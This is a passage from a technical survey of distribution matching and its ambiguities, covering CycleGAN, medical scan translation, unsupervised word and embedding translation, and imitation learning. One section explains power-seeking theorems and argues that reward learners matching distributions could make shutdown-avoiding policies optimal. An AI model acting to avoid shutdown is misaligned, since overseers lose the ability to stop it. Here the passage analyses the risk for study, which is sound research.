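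Melnyk and colleagues also have a version for paired data. It compares the good and bad answers to each prompt and requires the distribution of these differences to dominate that of the reference policy. This controls how many pairs have large or small differences, but not which pairs have them.

Training may avoid the bad solutions even though the loss permits them. At the start, π equals π₀ and every score is zero. The logistic h decreases as its argument rises, so its gradient pushes every good score up and every bad score down. Training therefore starts by favouring policies that improve on each example. Melnyk and colleagues applied the method to Merlinite, a model with 7 billion parameters, and reported that it was among the highest-scoring models of that size on the AlpacaEval leaderboard in 2024. This is evidence that the method can improve real answers, though a leaderboard average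 gives little information about the order among good answers. Methods based on one-dimensional transport have since spread, and *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (Nguyen, 2025) lists preference alignment for language models among their applications.

### Permutations of a reward over finitely many states

With finitely many equally weighted states, as in the four-state example, the match set consists of all permutations of the true reward, known as its permutation orbit. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies these orbits for a different purpose, which is to find what optimal policies have in common across most reward functions.

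*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the idea with a simplified game of Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can finish the game at either a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways, and survival is best in four of them, with death best in the other two. Going right keeps two outcomes available, and the highest value is more likely to be on one of those two than on death, so the player can prefer going right without valuing survival for its own sake.

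The theorem of Turner and colleagues concerns policies that maximise average reward per step in the long run, in environments with finitely many states that the agent can fully observe. Each policy eventually spends certain shares of its time in certain states, and these shares form a long-run distribution. Let D and D′ be two sets of long-run distributions that the agent can reach from its current state. The theorem has two conditions:

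- Swapping pairs of states turns D′ into a subset of D, so D contains a copy of D′.
- The states that occur in D or D′ do not occur in any other reachable long-run distribution that is the unique best one for some reward.

Under these conditions, for every reward function, at least as many permutations make something in D optimal but nothing in D′ as make something in D′ optimal but nothing in D. If D also contains a distribution that lies outside the copy and is the unique best one for some reward, the same statement with D and D′ swapped is false. Turner and colleagues have a related result for agents that discount future rewards, but it requires a closer symmetry between the parts of the environment that each action leads to.

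Suppose the agent can reach a shutdown state, which it can never leave, and at least one other state where it could remain forever. As a corollary, for every reward function, at least as many permutations of its rewards make it optimal to end up somewhere other than shutdown as make shutdown optimal. With three other such states, four distinct rewards and no better cycles between states, shutdown is best in 6 of the 24 permutations and another state is best in 18.

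Combining this theorem with distribution matching gives a further result, which is an inference and not part of the theorem. If a learner knows only how rewards are distributed over equally weighted states, and the environment meets the theorem's conditions, then at least half of the matching rewards that favour either keeping options open or shutting down favour keeping options open. Suppose the true reward is highest at shutdown, because the agent should stop when its task is complete. In the four-state version, three quarters of the matching rewards would then lead an optimal agent to avoid shutdown.

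The inference depends on counting every permutation equally. Turner and colleagues say that people may be more likely to specify some rewards than others, and that designers usually try to specify good ones. For a learner that matches distributions, equal counting is somewhat better justified because all the permutations have the same loss, though training may still favour some of them. The inference also requires the states to have equal weight in the training data. If shutdown is rare there, a permutation that swaps it with a common state changes the reward distribution, and the match set is no longer the whole orbit. Finally, the agent must act on the reward it has learned. Turner and Tadepalli extend the theory beyond optimal policies to any decision procedure whose choices change in a suitable way when we permute its parameters, but they caution that reinforcement learning does not necessarily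 produce a policy that is best understood as maximising its reward.

Whether optimisation increases the tendency also depends on the reference policy. In the Pac-Man example, suppose π₀ makes death, the cherry and the apple equally likely. For any β, the player then dies in one third of games under the exponential policy, averaged over the six assignments, which is the same rate as under π₀. If π₀ instead goes left or right with equal probability, the player dies in half of games, and choosing the best outcome under a random assignment reduces this to one third.

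## Experiments in which matching found the wrong map

Even when a wrong function has a perfect distributional loss, training may never reach it. To find out whether it does, researchers use tasks whose answers they know but withhold from the learner. Most of these tests come from unpaired image translation, where errors such as a 7 turning into a 4 are easy to see.

### The CycleGAN loss

Suppose we have line drawings of shoes and photographs of shoes, and we want a function G that turns each drawing into a photograph of the same shoe. No drawing comes with its photograph. CycleGAN, which Jun-Yan Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains G together with a second network F that turns photographs back into drawings. Each collection has its own adversarial discriminator. With μ for the distribution of drawings and ν for that of photographs, the loss is

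L(G, F) = D(G_#μ, ν) + D(F_#ν, μ) + λ·(E‖F(G(x)) − x‖ + E‖G(F(y)) − y‖),

where D is the difference between distributions that a discriminator estimates and λ is a weight. The last bracket is the cycle-consistency loss. It measures how far an image is from the original after a translation there and back.

This round trip prevents some failures. If G turned every drawing into the same boot, F could not restore the different drawings. But the loss compares only the original drawing with the restored one, so the photograph in between can still show the wrong shoe.

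To see this, suppose that G and F have zero loss, and let m be any measure-preserving automorphism of the drawings. Replace G with G∘m and F with m⁻¹∘F. All four terms are still zero:

- G∘m rearranges the drawings before translating them, so its outputs still have distribution ν.
- F turns ν into μ, and m⁻¹ preserves μ, so m⁻¹∘F also matches.
- A drawing returns to itself, because m⁻¹(F(G(m(x)))) = m⁻¹(m(x)) = x.
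- A photograph returns to itself, because G(m(m⁻¹(F(y)))) = G(F(y)) = y.

The new return network undoes the rearrangement, so the round trip cannot reveal it. Similarly, a translator who swaps "left" and "right" when translating into French, and swaps them again when translating back, recovers every English sentence.

Moriakov and colleagues prove this result and its converse. If (G′, F′) is another pair with zero loss, then G′ = G∘m for exactly one automorphism m, namely F∘G′. The zero-loss pairs therefore correspond one to one with the automorphisms of the source. Cycle-consistency excludes functions with no inverse, such as the doubling map, but it excludes none of the 24 matches in the four-state example, because they all have inverses.

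Some automorphisms cut up and rearrange a space too wildly for any neural network to represent, but others are smooth. Suppose an invertible generative model produces images from normally distributed latent variables. We can recover an image's latent variables, rotate them and generate a new image. The rotation preserves the normal distribution, so the whole procedure preserves the distribution of images. Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation*, prove that a continuous measure-preserving map other than the identity exists whenever the images have a continuous, positive density on a region without holes.

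### Nearly perfect solutions and the identity term

Training never brings the loss to exactly zero, and users of CycleGAN often add an identity term. In the version that Moriakov and colleagues analyse, it penalises each network for changing its input:

α·(E‖G(x) − x‖ + E‖F(y) − y‖).

If G and F have total loss L_ext with this term included, then the rearranged pair has a total loss of at most

max(C, 1)·L_ext + 2α·E‖m(x) − x‖,

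where C is the largest factor by which m⁻¹ stretches distances. For a rotation or reflection C is 1, so the rearrangement adds at most 2α times the average distance that it moves an image. A small α therefore guarantees that the rearranged solution is nearly as good as the original. A large α can make it worse, but it also penalises the correct translation when the two kinds of image look very different, as MR and CT scans do. Moriakov and colleagues advise against using CycleGAN for critical tasks of that kind.

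They measured the effect on two types of brain scan, T1 and FLAIR, which show the same head with different contrast. They trained four models with different values of α, then flipped the translated images left to right because they expected a flip to approximately preserve the distribution of scans. They measured accuracy as the peak signal-to-noise ratio against the true scan, in decibels, where higher is better.

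| Weight α | Loss | Loss after flip | Accuracy, T1 to FLAIR | Accuracy after flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 23.8 | 15.4 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 2.31 | 24.6 | 15.5 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 4.62 | 24.0 | 15.2 |
| 40 | 3.36 | 11.27 | 24.6 | 16.0 |

Without the identity term, flipping raised the loss by only about a fifth, though it lowered accuracy by 8.4 decibels, or roughly seven times the squared error. With the identity term, the flipped images had three to five times the loss of the unflipped ones. The term works here because the correct translation leaves every part of the head where it is. It hardly improved the accuracy of the unflipped translations, which stayed around 24 decibels.

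None of the four models learned the flip. Moriakov and colleagues applied it afterwards, so the table shows that the loss would have done little to prevent a flip, but it doesn't show that training produces one. Their networks also had skip connections, which carry details of the input directly to the output and make it easy to leave the image unflipped.

### How one digit becomes another

In another experiment, Moriakov and colleagues did find a rearrangement that training had produced. They drew both collections from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, so the natural translation was to leave every image unchanged. They used a separate classifier to identify the digits before and after translation, and found that the networks had instead learned something close to a permutation of the digits, with short cycles such as turning 2 into 6 and 6 into 2.

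Moriakov and colleagues suggest an explanation that treats an image as a digit plus a style, such as slant and thickness. Suppose that G receives a thin, upright 2 and draws a thin, upright 6. The discriminator classifies the image as real because it looks like a real 6. If 2s and 6s are about equally common and G also turns 6s into 2s, the output contains each digit in the right proportion. The return network then turns the 6 back into a 2. Because both translations preserve the style, the result can match the original almost pixel for pixel. Every term of the loss is small, although G translates every 2 and every 6 incorrectly.

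This run shows that ordinary training can end at a wrong solution, but not how often it does. The design also made the correct solution harder to find, because the networks had no skip connections and had to redraw each digit from a compressed representation, so they could not copy it.

### Rotated digits and shoes

Shrestha and Fu tested nine published translation methods, including CycleGAN, on tasks where the target images are rotated by 90 degrees. One task translates MNIST digits into rotated digits, and another translates line drawings of shoes into rotated photographs. Their own method, diversified distribution matching, has a separate discriminator for each label, so the translated 7s have to look like rotated 7s. It needs the labels only during training.

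The researchers knew the correct output for each digit and shoe, so they could score content and realism separately. For content they used LPIPS, which compares a translated image with the correct one using features from a trained vision network. For realism they used FID, a distributional measure that compares the whole set of translated images with the real target set. Lower scores are better on both. Four of the nine methods cannot handle images as small as MNIST digits, so the digit results below cover only the other five, with CycleGAN appearing both with and without its identity term.

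| Method, digits to rotated digits | Content error (LPIPS) | Realism error (FID) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching within each digit label | 0.11 | 16.07 |
| U-GAT-IT | 0.25 | 11.67 |
| UNIT | 0.25 | 19.15 |
| CycleGAN with identity term | 0.27 | 34.01 |
| MUNIT | 0.28 | 15.96 |
| StarGAN-v2 | 0.28 | 32.20 |
| CycleGAN without identity term | 0.34 | 16.11 |

CycleGAN without the identity term matched the target collection as well as the method with labels did, but its content error was three times as large. U-GAT-IT scored best on realism even though its content error was more than twice the lowest. The errors arose because the baselines sometimes turned a digit into a rotated picture of a different digit, as the sample images show.

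The shoe results are harder to interpret. With four types of footwear as labels, Shrestha and Fu's method had a content error of 0.29, compared with 0.38 to 0.65 for the other methods. But its realism error was 40, and theirs ranged from 55 to 199. Methods that match the target collection this badly may produce the wrong shoes because training went poorly, not because several maps would match it perfectly. Adversarial training is often unstable, which is one reason *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* gives for replacing it. The comparison with ZeroDIM is still informative, because that method used the same labels and had a content error of 0.38. The benefit therefore depends on how a method uses its labels as well as on having them.

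A third task was to turn photographs of celebrities into Bitmoji cartoon faces and back. The researchers used CLIP, a model that relates images to text, to label each image automatically by sex and by whether the hair was black. Matching within these groups produced the most realistic images in both directions. But the photographs have no correct cartoon versions to compare with, so the researchers could judge the content only by eye.

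Shrestha and Fu chose the 90-degree turn because existing methods struggle with large geometric changes. Convolutional networks more easily learn to leave shapes roughly where they are, so error rates on rotated images are weak evidence about tasks where the correct translation changes only colour or texture.

### The same tasks with a few known pairs

Shrestha and colleagues repeated the digit and shoe tasks in 2026 with anchors instead of labels. Their theorem requires one anchor and a sparse function. To encourage sparsity in the digit task, they nudged 102 of an image's 1,024 pixels by small random amounts and penalised the total change in the output. Nudging one pixel at a time produced misaligned digits, probably because it gives a much noisier estimate.

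The first experiment tested the method on points in a plane. Without an anchor, the translated points covered the correct region but went to the wrong places in it, with an average error of 0.83. One anchor reduced the average error to 0.17.

For the rotated digits, they trained the model with and without each ingredient. The error is the root-mean-square pixel difference from the correct image, and the ± figures give its spread across test images.

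| Ingredients | Error |
|---|---|
| Distribution matching | 0.50 ± 0.19 |
| Matching and sparsity | 0.63 ± 0.19 |
| Matching and one anchor | 0.65 ± 0.12 |
| Matching, sparsity and one anchor | 0.20 ± 0.06 |

Neither ingredient helped alone, which fits the theorem, because it requires both. Published methods without labels had errors between 0.60 and 0.81.

Matching within digit labels had an error of 0.35, lower than those methods but higher than using one anchor with sparsity. A likely reason is that labels prevent a 7 from being mapped to a 4 but allow it to be mapped to a different 7. Swapping thin 7s with thick ones can preserve the distribution of 7s while producing a large pixel error, even though every digit is correct.

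The digit task suits the sparsity assumption well. A quarter turn moves each pixel to one new position, so every output pixel depends on exactly one input pixel, and no invertible map can be sparser. The shoe task fits the assumption less well, and its content error fell as anchors were added, from 0.400 with one anchor to 0.390 with two, 0.379 with five and 0.320 with ten. With one anchor, the method did no better than StarGAN-v2 (0.39) or ZeroDIM (0.38). Shrestha and colleagues suggest that real images are only approximately sparse and that training does not find the exact optimum. Ten anchors brought the error close to the 0.29 achieved with a label for every image.

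They also translated between two measurements of lung-cancer cells, gene activity and DNA accessibility. Each measurement normally destroys the cell, so pairs are scarce. Here too, a single pair helped meaningfully only when combined with sparsity.

Most of these figures describe the spread across images, not across training runs. To check whether the choice of anchor matters, Shrestha and colleagues trained the digit model five times with different anchors, for 20,000 steps instead of 50,000. The average error was 0.367, with a standard deviation of 0.094. The shorter training makes this hard to compare with the 0.20 above, but a single anchor evidently did not guarantee the best result at that stage.

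### Tumours that appeared and disappeared

By 2018, several groups had proposed translating medical scans from one type to another, such as MR to CT, for doctors to read. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018, *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*) tested what happens when the two collections of scans contain different shares of sick patients.

"Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation" describes an experiment in translating FLAIR brain scans into T1 images. The researchers used 1,700 simulated scans, half of them with tumours. They trained eleven CycleGAN models, keeping the share of FLAIR training images with tumours at 50 per cent and varying the share of T1 training images with tumours from 0 to 100 per cent. They then translated 300 new scans and used a classifier in place of a doctor to decide which translations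 showed a tumour. The true T1 image was available for every scan, so they could also measure the pixel error.

A larger share of the translated images showed a tumour when a larger share of the T1 training images did. A model trained with only healthy T1 images removed tumours from the scans of sick patients, and one trained with only tumour images added them to the scans of healthy patients.

Unlike in the confusion of digits, the correct translation here usually does not match the target distribution. If half the source images contain tumours and none of the target images do, a correct translator produces tumours in half its outputs, and a discriminator can identify those images as translated. To match a target in which p per cent of images contain tumours, a translator given these source images has to change the diagnosis of at least |p − 50| in every 100 patients. A correct translation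 can match perfectly only when p is 50, and in that case a translator that swaps healthy and sick patients could match too.

A tumour can disappear from the translated image even though the return network has to restore it on the round trip, because the first network can encode the missing details in a form that is hard to see. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, describes how CycleGAN learned to hide features of the source image in this way. The translated scan can therefore look healthy to a doctor and still contain enough information for the return network to redraw the tumour.

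Cohen and colleagues also trained 22 models on paired images, with the same tumour share in both collections. Eleven had a discriminator that received the source and target images together. Their diagnoses were more stable than CycleGAN's, but the pixel error still varied with the share of tumours. The other eleven were trained only on the pixel difference from the correct image, with no distribution matching, and were the most consistent. They failed clearly only when the training data contained no tumours. When every training image contained a tumour, they could still translate healthy scans, probably because those images also included healthy tissue.

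The trend across eleven settings is good evidence for the direction of the effect. Its exact size is less certain, because each setting had only one model of each type and the classifier was right only 80 per cent of the time. Cohen and colleagues also chose the most extreme settings deliberately, and they called their opening example a caricature. They recommended that doctors not interpret such translations directly, but did not object to using them as extra training data for other models.

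The 2021 review repeated the warning and suggested an additional loss that compares images within annotated regions, such as the outline of a tumour. Matching within labels could also help, since it would compare tumour scans only with tumour scans, whatever their share in each collection. However, it would need a diagnosis for every training scan and would not help if the target collection contained no tumours. The problem also extends beyond CycleGAN. Shrestha and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that distribution matching is still central to newer translation methods, including flow matching.

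### Imitating an expert with a different body

A robot could learn to walk by imitating an animal, but its joints and the animal's have no shared coordinates. Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, therefore compare distances within each body's own space. They start from a policy's occupancy measure, which is the distribution of the states it visits and the actions it takes there. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, call this the policy's statistical "footprint".

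The Gromov–Wasserstein distance between two footprints comes from the formula

GW² = min over u of Σ |d_E(x, x′) − d_A(y, y′)|²·u(x, y)·u(x′, y′),

where x and x′ are points in the expert's footprint, y and y′ are points in the imitator's, and u is a way of pairing the two footprints. The distance is zero if some pairing makes every distance between two expert points equal to the distance between the corresponding imitator points.

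Suppose an expert walks along a corridor through positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, where 3 is the goal. An imitator that visits 0, −1, −2 and −3 has the same distances between its positions, so the Gromov–Wasserstein distance is zero even though the imitator has walked away from the goal. If the state records only position, the order of the visits doesn't matter either, so an imitator that walks from 3 to 0 also matches perfectly.

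The theorem of Fickinger and colleagues assumes that distance-preserving maps of the states and actions turn the expert's environment into the imitator's, with the same rewards, starting probabilities and effects of actions. If the expert is optimal, any policy that minimises the Gromov–Wasserstein distance is isometric to an optimal policy for the imitator. This means that a distance-preserving map takes the distribution of states and actions visited under one policy to the distribution visited under the other. The learner does not need to know the maps between the environments, but the policy it finds may not be optimal. Gromov's theorem has a similar ambiguity, because the recovered map might be a mirror image.

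In the maze experiment, the imitator's maze was a reflection of the expert's. The imitator learned an optimal route to the goal from one demonstration, without any reward. This shows that the method can transfer behaviour to a reflected environment, but it doesn't test the ambiguity, because the maze is shaped so that any policy isometric to an optimal one is also optimal. Using the same method, an agent also learned to swing up a pole on a cart by imitating a pendulum, although the two systems have different numbers of dimensions.

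The ambiguity appeared when a simulated two-legged walker imitated a running cheetah. Moving forward is optimal, and moving backward is isometric to it, so Fickinger and colleagues expected training to find one of the two. It did, and the direction depended on the random seed, which sets the initial network and the random choices during training. The paper doesn't report how many seeds led to each direction.

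The paper proposes running several seeds to find an optimal policy. Repeating the training produces candidate policies, but the Gromov–Wasserstein distance doesn't distinguish the forward walker from the backward one, so someone has to choose between them by watching them or measuring their speed. In the paper's plots, the training reward converges consistently across five seeds in each environment, as we would expect if both directions score equally well.

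Even a rare true reward can provide the missing information. In another maze test, Fickinger and colleagues added a reward that was zero except at the end of the maze. A standard reinforcement learner given only this reward learned nothing useful. An imitator given both the reward and the Gromov–Wasserstein signal did about as well as a learner that had a demonstration from its own maze.

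## Experiments in which matching found the right map

Some researchers have recovered most of the true function by matching distributions without any paired examples. The clearest successes are in language, where programs have translated words, and later whole passages, between vector spaces with unrelated coordinates. These results are consistent with the theorems because each method also restricts or favours certain functions.

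### Translating words without a dictionary

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. If we train one set of vectors on English text and another on Spanish text, each set has its own arbitrary coordinates, and nothing links "cat" to "gato". Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, looked for a single 300 × 300 matrix W that carries the English vectors onto the Spanish ones. Their method has three steps:

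- Train W against a discriminator that tries to tell mapped English vectors from real Spanish ones, while keeping W close to orthogonal. An orthogonal matrix can only rotate or reflect, so it preserves all distances between words.
- Collect frequent words that are each other's nearest neighbours after the mapping, treat them as a dictionary, and compute the orthogonal matrix that fits them best.
- Translate each word as its nearest neighbour in the other language, with a correction for crowded regions, whose words would otherwise be the nearest neighbour of too many others.

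The test used 1,500 words per language pair, and each word had 200,000 candidate translations. For comparison, the researchers fitted an orthogonal matrix to a real dictionary of 5,000 words. The table gives the percentage of words translated correctly.

| From English to | With a dictionary | Matching alone | Matching, then refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.4 | 75.7 | 81.7 |
| French | 81.1 | 77.8 | 82.3 |
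| German | 73.5 | 70.1 | 74.0 |
| Russian | 51.7 | 37.2 | 44.0 |
| Chinese | 42.7 | 23.4 | 32.5 |
| Esperanto | 29.3 | 18.6 | 28.2 |

For the three western European languages, the method did as well without a dictionary as with one. For Russian and Chinese, it did 8 to 10 points worse without one, but still far better than guessing.

The researchers chose settings and decided when to stop training without using a dictionary. They translated the 10,000 most frequent words and averaged the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction) between each mapped word and its supposed translation. This average, which requires no correct translations, closely followed the true accuracy during training.

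Earlier work with paired data did influence the design, though, because it gave Conneau and colleagues good evidence about what kind of map to look for. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues used 5,000 known word pairs to show that a linear map works for this task and that multilayer networks do no better. In 2015, Xing and colleagues found that requiring the matrix to be orthogonal improves the translations.

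### Why rigid maps have few alternatives

Only one distance-preserving map carries the corners of a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 onto the corners of a copy somewhere else. An equilateral triangle would allow six such maps, because it has six symmetries. If the map can bend and stretch space freely, all six assignments of corners are possible for either triangle.

The same reasoning works for a cloud of word vectors. Suppose the true map R is orthogonal and matches the two clouds exactly. Another orthogonal matrix W matches them too if and only if S = R⁻¹W preserves the input distribution μ. S must then preserve the covariance matrix Σ, which means

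SΣSᵀ = Σ.

If the cloud has a different variance along each of its principal axes, this equation implies that S maps every axis to itself, either unchanged or reversed. In 300 dimensions that leaves 2³⁰⁰ candidates, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. But reversing an axis preserves μ only if the cloud is symmetric along it. If the cloud has a longer tail on one side of every axis, S must be the identity, so W = R.

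Conneau and colleagues tried aligning only the means and covariances and then working out the signs of the axes. That failed, and they suggest that adversarial training succeeds because it uses all the moments of the distribution.

The irregular shape of the cloud matters as much as the rigidity of the map. If the cloud were a normal distribution with unequal variances, all 2³⁰⁰ sign changes would still match it, and if the variances were equal, every rotation would. An irregular shape doesn't help when the map is flexible. *Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation* (de Bézenac, Ayed and Gallinari, 2019) constructs an infinite family of matching maps between any two continuous distributions in two or more dimensions. The construction rotates a normal distribution partway through the translation, as in the earlier example with rotated latent variables, so cycle-consistency doesn't exclude these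 maps either.

### Distant languages and mismatched text

If rigidity explains the successes, the method should perform worse when the two clouds differ more in shape. In *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) tested the method on languages that Conneau and colleagues had not used. They compared it with an easily obtained form of supervision, which fits the matrix to words that are spelled the same in both languages.

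They measured how differently the two clouds are arranged by linking each word to its nearest neighbours and comparing the eigenvalues of the resulting graphs. Identical graphs have a difference of 0. The accuracies are again percentages.

| Languages | Matching | Identical spellings | Graph difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.9 | 82.6 | 2.07 |
| English–Polish | 46.8 | 52.6 | 2.56 |
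| English–Turkish | 32.7 | 39.2 | 3.14 |
| English–Hungarian | 45.1 | 46.6 | 3.27 |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.6 | 24.4 | 3.98 |
| English–Greek | 0.1 | 43.0 | 5.01 |
| English–Estonian | 0.0 | 31.5 | 6.61 |
| English–Finnish | 0.1 | 28.0 | 7.33 |

The correlation between accuracy and graph similarity is strong (0.89), but it comes from only eight language pairs. Accuracy for Finnish was still zero even with a corpus of 1.7 billion words, similar in size to the English one.

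Matching also depended on the text and the algorithm used to train the vectors. For English and Spanish, it worked when both sets of vectors came from the same kind of text (Wikipedia, parliamentary proceedings or medical documents), but accuracy fell to nearly zero when the kinds differed. Accuracy also fell from 82 per cent to zero when the researchers trained the Spanish vectors with a different algorithm. The new Spanish vectors did about as well as the old ones on tests within Spanish, but their geometry differed from that of the English vectors. *GRI* (2023) still describes differences in subject matter and between dissimilar languages as cases where the assumption of similar geometry fails.

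The column for identical spellings shows that good linear maps exist for Greek, Estonian and Finnish.

With that supervision, a matrix of the same kind translated 28 to 43 per cent of the words correctly. Søgaard and colleagues mention that, depending on the random seed, about one run in ten for these three languages was as accurate as the runs for Turkish. Part of the problem was therefore that training failed to find a good map that existed. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether the failed runs matched the clouds in the wrong way or never matched them at all.

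Reducing the vectors from 300 dimensions to 40 raised the accuracy to 14 per cent for Estonian, 15 per cent for Finnish and 24 per cent for Greek, but lowered it to 50 per cent for Spanish. *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2020) suggests that the increases occurred because the graphs of two languages become more similar in fewer dimensions.

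### Translating between text-embedding models

Text embeddings represent whole passages as vectors, as word embeddings do for words, and companies store large databases of them for search. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether someone who stole such a database, but had no access to the model that produced it, could translate the vectors into the space of a model they knew and learn about the documents.

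The vec2vec method uses small neural networks to map vectors from both models into a shared space and out again. Discriminators compare distributions in the shared space and in each model's own space. Two further losses penalize changes to a vector after it is mapped into the shared space and back, and after it is translated to the other model's space and back. A third penalizes differences in the dot products between pairs of vectors across the two models' spaces, which pushes a flexible network towards a rigid map.

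For each pair of models, they trained on a million passages embedded by one model and a million different passages embedded by the other, all from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. They then checked how often the correct vector was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translated one.

Three of the five main text models (GTE, E5 and Stella) share the BERT architecture. Between these, leaving the vectors unchanged gives the right answer at least 99 per cent of the time, so success there is no evidence for vec2vec. The other 14 combinations are the real test, because unchanged vectors scored 0 per cent on them, while vec2vec scored between 82 and 100 per cent.

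The results were much weaker in less similar conditions. On hospital records, the same 14 translators scored between 1 and 60 per cent, though the correct record usually ranked much higher than it would by chance. Translating into CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, gave scores between 0 and 35 per cent.

Jha and colleagues also removed parts of the method for one pair, GTE to GTR, where the full version scored 91 per cent. Without the dot-product loss, it scored 0. This fits the rigidity explanation, but removing any one of the translation round trip, the discriminators in the shared space or the tuning of the settings also gave 0, so the experiment can't show that rigidity was decisive.

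Because adversarial training is unstable, Jha and colleagues trained from several random initialisations and kept the best run. Choosing that run by its accuracy on known pairs would add information about the pairs, and could by itself pick the right map out of several that match the distribution equally well. Choosing it by training loss would add no such information.

A follow-up makes this worry less serious. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, considers the original method expensive and unstable, and replaces it with a nearly orthogonal linear map and no adversarial training. The procedure first groups each model's vectors into 20 clusters. It then looks for the pairing of clusters that makes the similarities within one space line up with those in the other:

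maximise Σ S^A(i, j)·S^B(π(i), π(j)) over all permutations π,

where S^A(i, j) is the similarity between the centres of clusters i and j in the first space, and S^B is the same for the second. This resembles the Gromov–Wasserstein method for imitating an expert with a different body, because it uses only relations inside each space. The program tries 30 starting points and keeps the pairing with the highest score, which requires no labels. It repeats the clustering and pairing 30 times, combines the results into rough matches between individual vectors, and fits and refines a linear map.

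With 60,000 sentences instead of two million, the right answer came first in 96 to 100 per cent of cases across all 20 combinations. Three runs of each gave almost identical results. For E5 to GTR, the hardest case for vec2vec, accuracy was 96 per cent instead of 82. A run took under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, against one to seven days on a graphics processor for vec2vec. (Dar compared these results with the published vec2vec figures and did not rerun the original code.)

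Dar changed one setting after seeing results. Between GTR and GTE the method often ended at a worse solution, and using 30 clusters instead of 20 mostly fixed this. But even the worse solutions were about 90 per cent accurate, so choosing the setting this way can't explain much of the success. The success of a simple linear map is also better evidence for a shared geometry than the original experiment, because a linear map has much less freedom to match clouds of different shapes.

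### Simple maps and small movements

Networks such as CycleGAN can bend the space of images almost arbitrarily, so rigidity can't explain why they translate images successfully. *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings* (Galanti, Wolf and Benaim, 2018) proposes that the intended map is usually the simplest one that matches, where complexity is related to the number of network layers a map needs. For example, to turn a drawing of a shoe into a photograph of the same shoe, a network mostly has to fill in colour and texture. Producing a different but equally realistic shoe for every drawing would require a much more complex map. According to de Bézenac and colleagues, the theory also shows that only a few minimal-complexity maps exist. They object that complexity doesn't account for what a user wants to preserve in a particular task.

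Their own explanation is that training favours maps that move points only a little. Many translation networks are residual, meaning that each layer adds a correction to its input:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + vₙ(xₙ).

If the initial weights are small, every correction vₙ is small and the network starts close to the identity. Training then changes it as needed to match the target, and often ends near the match that moves the points least. When movement is measured by squared distance, this match is the gradient of a convex function from Brenier's theorem. The match that minimizes movement is also unique when movement is measured by other strictly convex functions of the displacement.

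De Bézenac and colleagues tested this by changing the scale of the initial weights. On a toy problem, CycleGAN found the correct pairs with a scale of 0.01 but not with a scale of 1. Over five runs at each scale, larger initial weights led to larger and more variable errors. When they added an explicit penalty on movement, CycleGAN found the correct pairs even with large initial weights. The matching loss was the same throughout, so this is good evidence that the initial weights determined which solution CycleGAN reached, at least on small problems.

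A preference for small movements is useful only when the true map moves points little. When the target was a shifted copy of the source, CycleGAN learned a sensible map. When the target was both shifted and rotated, it didn't. The correct map in the second case is still linear apart from the shift, so it is simple by most standards, and simplicity alone doesn't predict the failure. (CycleGAN used a fixed network, however, so this was not a direct test of choosing the smallest network that matches.)

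Another experiment shows the role of the assumption especially clearly. In the first collection of images, every 0 is on the left and every 1 is on the right. In the second, the positions are swapped. We could translate a left-hand 0 by changing it to a 1 in the same place or by moving it to the right, and both rules match the second collection perfectly. CycleGAN changed the digit and kept its position 99.9 per cent of the time, and never moved the digit instead.

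De Bézenac and colleagues got the other rule by changing the cost. They trained a classifier to find which features of the images encode position, and assigned zero cost to changes in those features. Their network then moved the digit and kept its identity in 83 per cent of cases. Both tasks used the same two collections of images, so the network could not have learned which rule was correct from the data alone, and the researchers had to supply that information through the cost.

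In the language experiments, the correct map moves nearly every point a long way, because separately trained vector spaces have unrelated coordinates. A preference for small movements therefore doesn't explain those results, so different methods select a match for different reasons.

### A method with a proof of ambiguity and better results

*AlignFlow* (Grover, Chute and colleagues, 2020) proves that its objective can have several solutions, and reports experiments in which the method often works better than CycleGAN. The method connects each collection of images to a shared set of normally distributed latent variables through an invertible network. To translate an image from B to A, it converts the image to latent variables with B's network, then converts those to an image with A's. Translating an image to the other collection and back returns the original exactly.

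The ambiguity comes from the latent variables. Let G_A and G_B turn latent variables into images of the two kinds, so the translation is G_A∘G_B⁻¹. If P reorders the latent coordinates, then

G_A∘P∘G_B⁻¹

is another translation. P preserves a normal distribution with equal variances, so the likelihood of the data doesn't change. (Grover and colleagues write the permutation as acting on the images, but the symmetry they use belongs to the latent variables.)

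They prove the ambiguity only for training by likelihood, and suggest that adding discriminators makes it less severe in practice. But if both networks match their collections perfectly, the reordered translation also turns the distribution of B into that of A, so discriminators can't detect it either. Any advantage of adding them has to come from how training proceeds or from which functions the networks can represent.

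The three datasets contain true pairs, which the researchers withheld during training and used to measure the mean squared error per pixel.

| Dataset and direction | CycleGAN | Likelihood only | Discriminators only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facades, A to B | 0.713 | 0.901 | 0.673 | 0.580 |
| Facades, B to A | 0.329 | 0.596 | 0.268 | 0.251 |
| Maps, A to B | 0.025 | 0.045 | 0.039 | 0.021 |
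| Maps, B to A | 0.095 | 0.175 | 0.112 | 0.090 |
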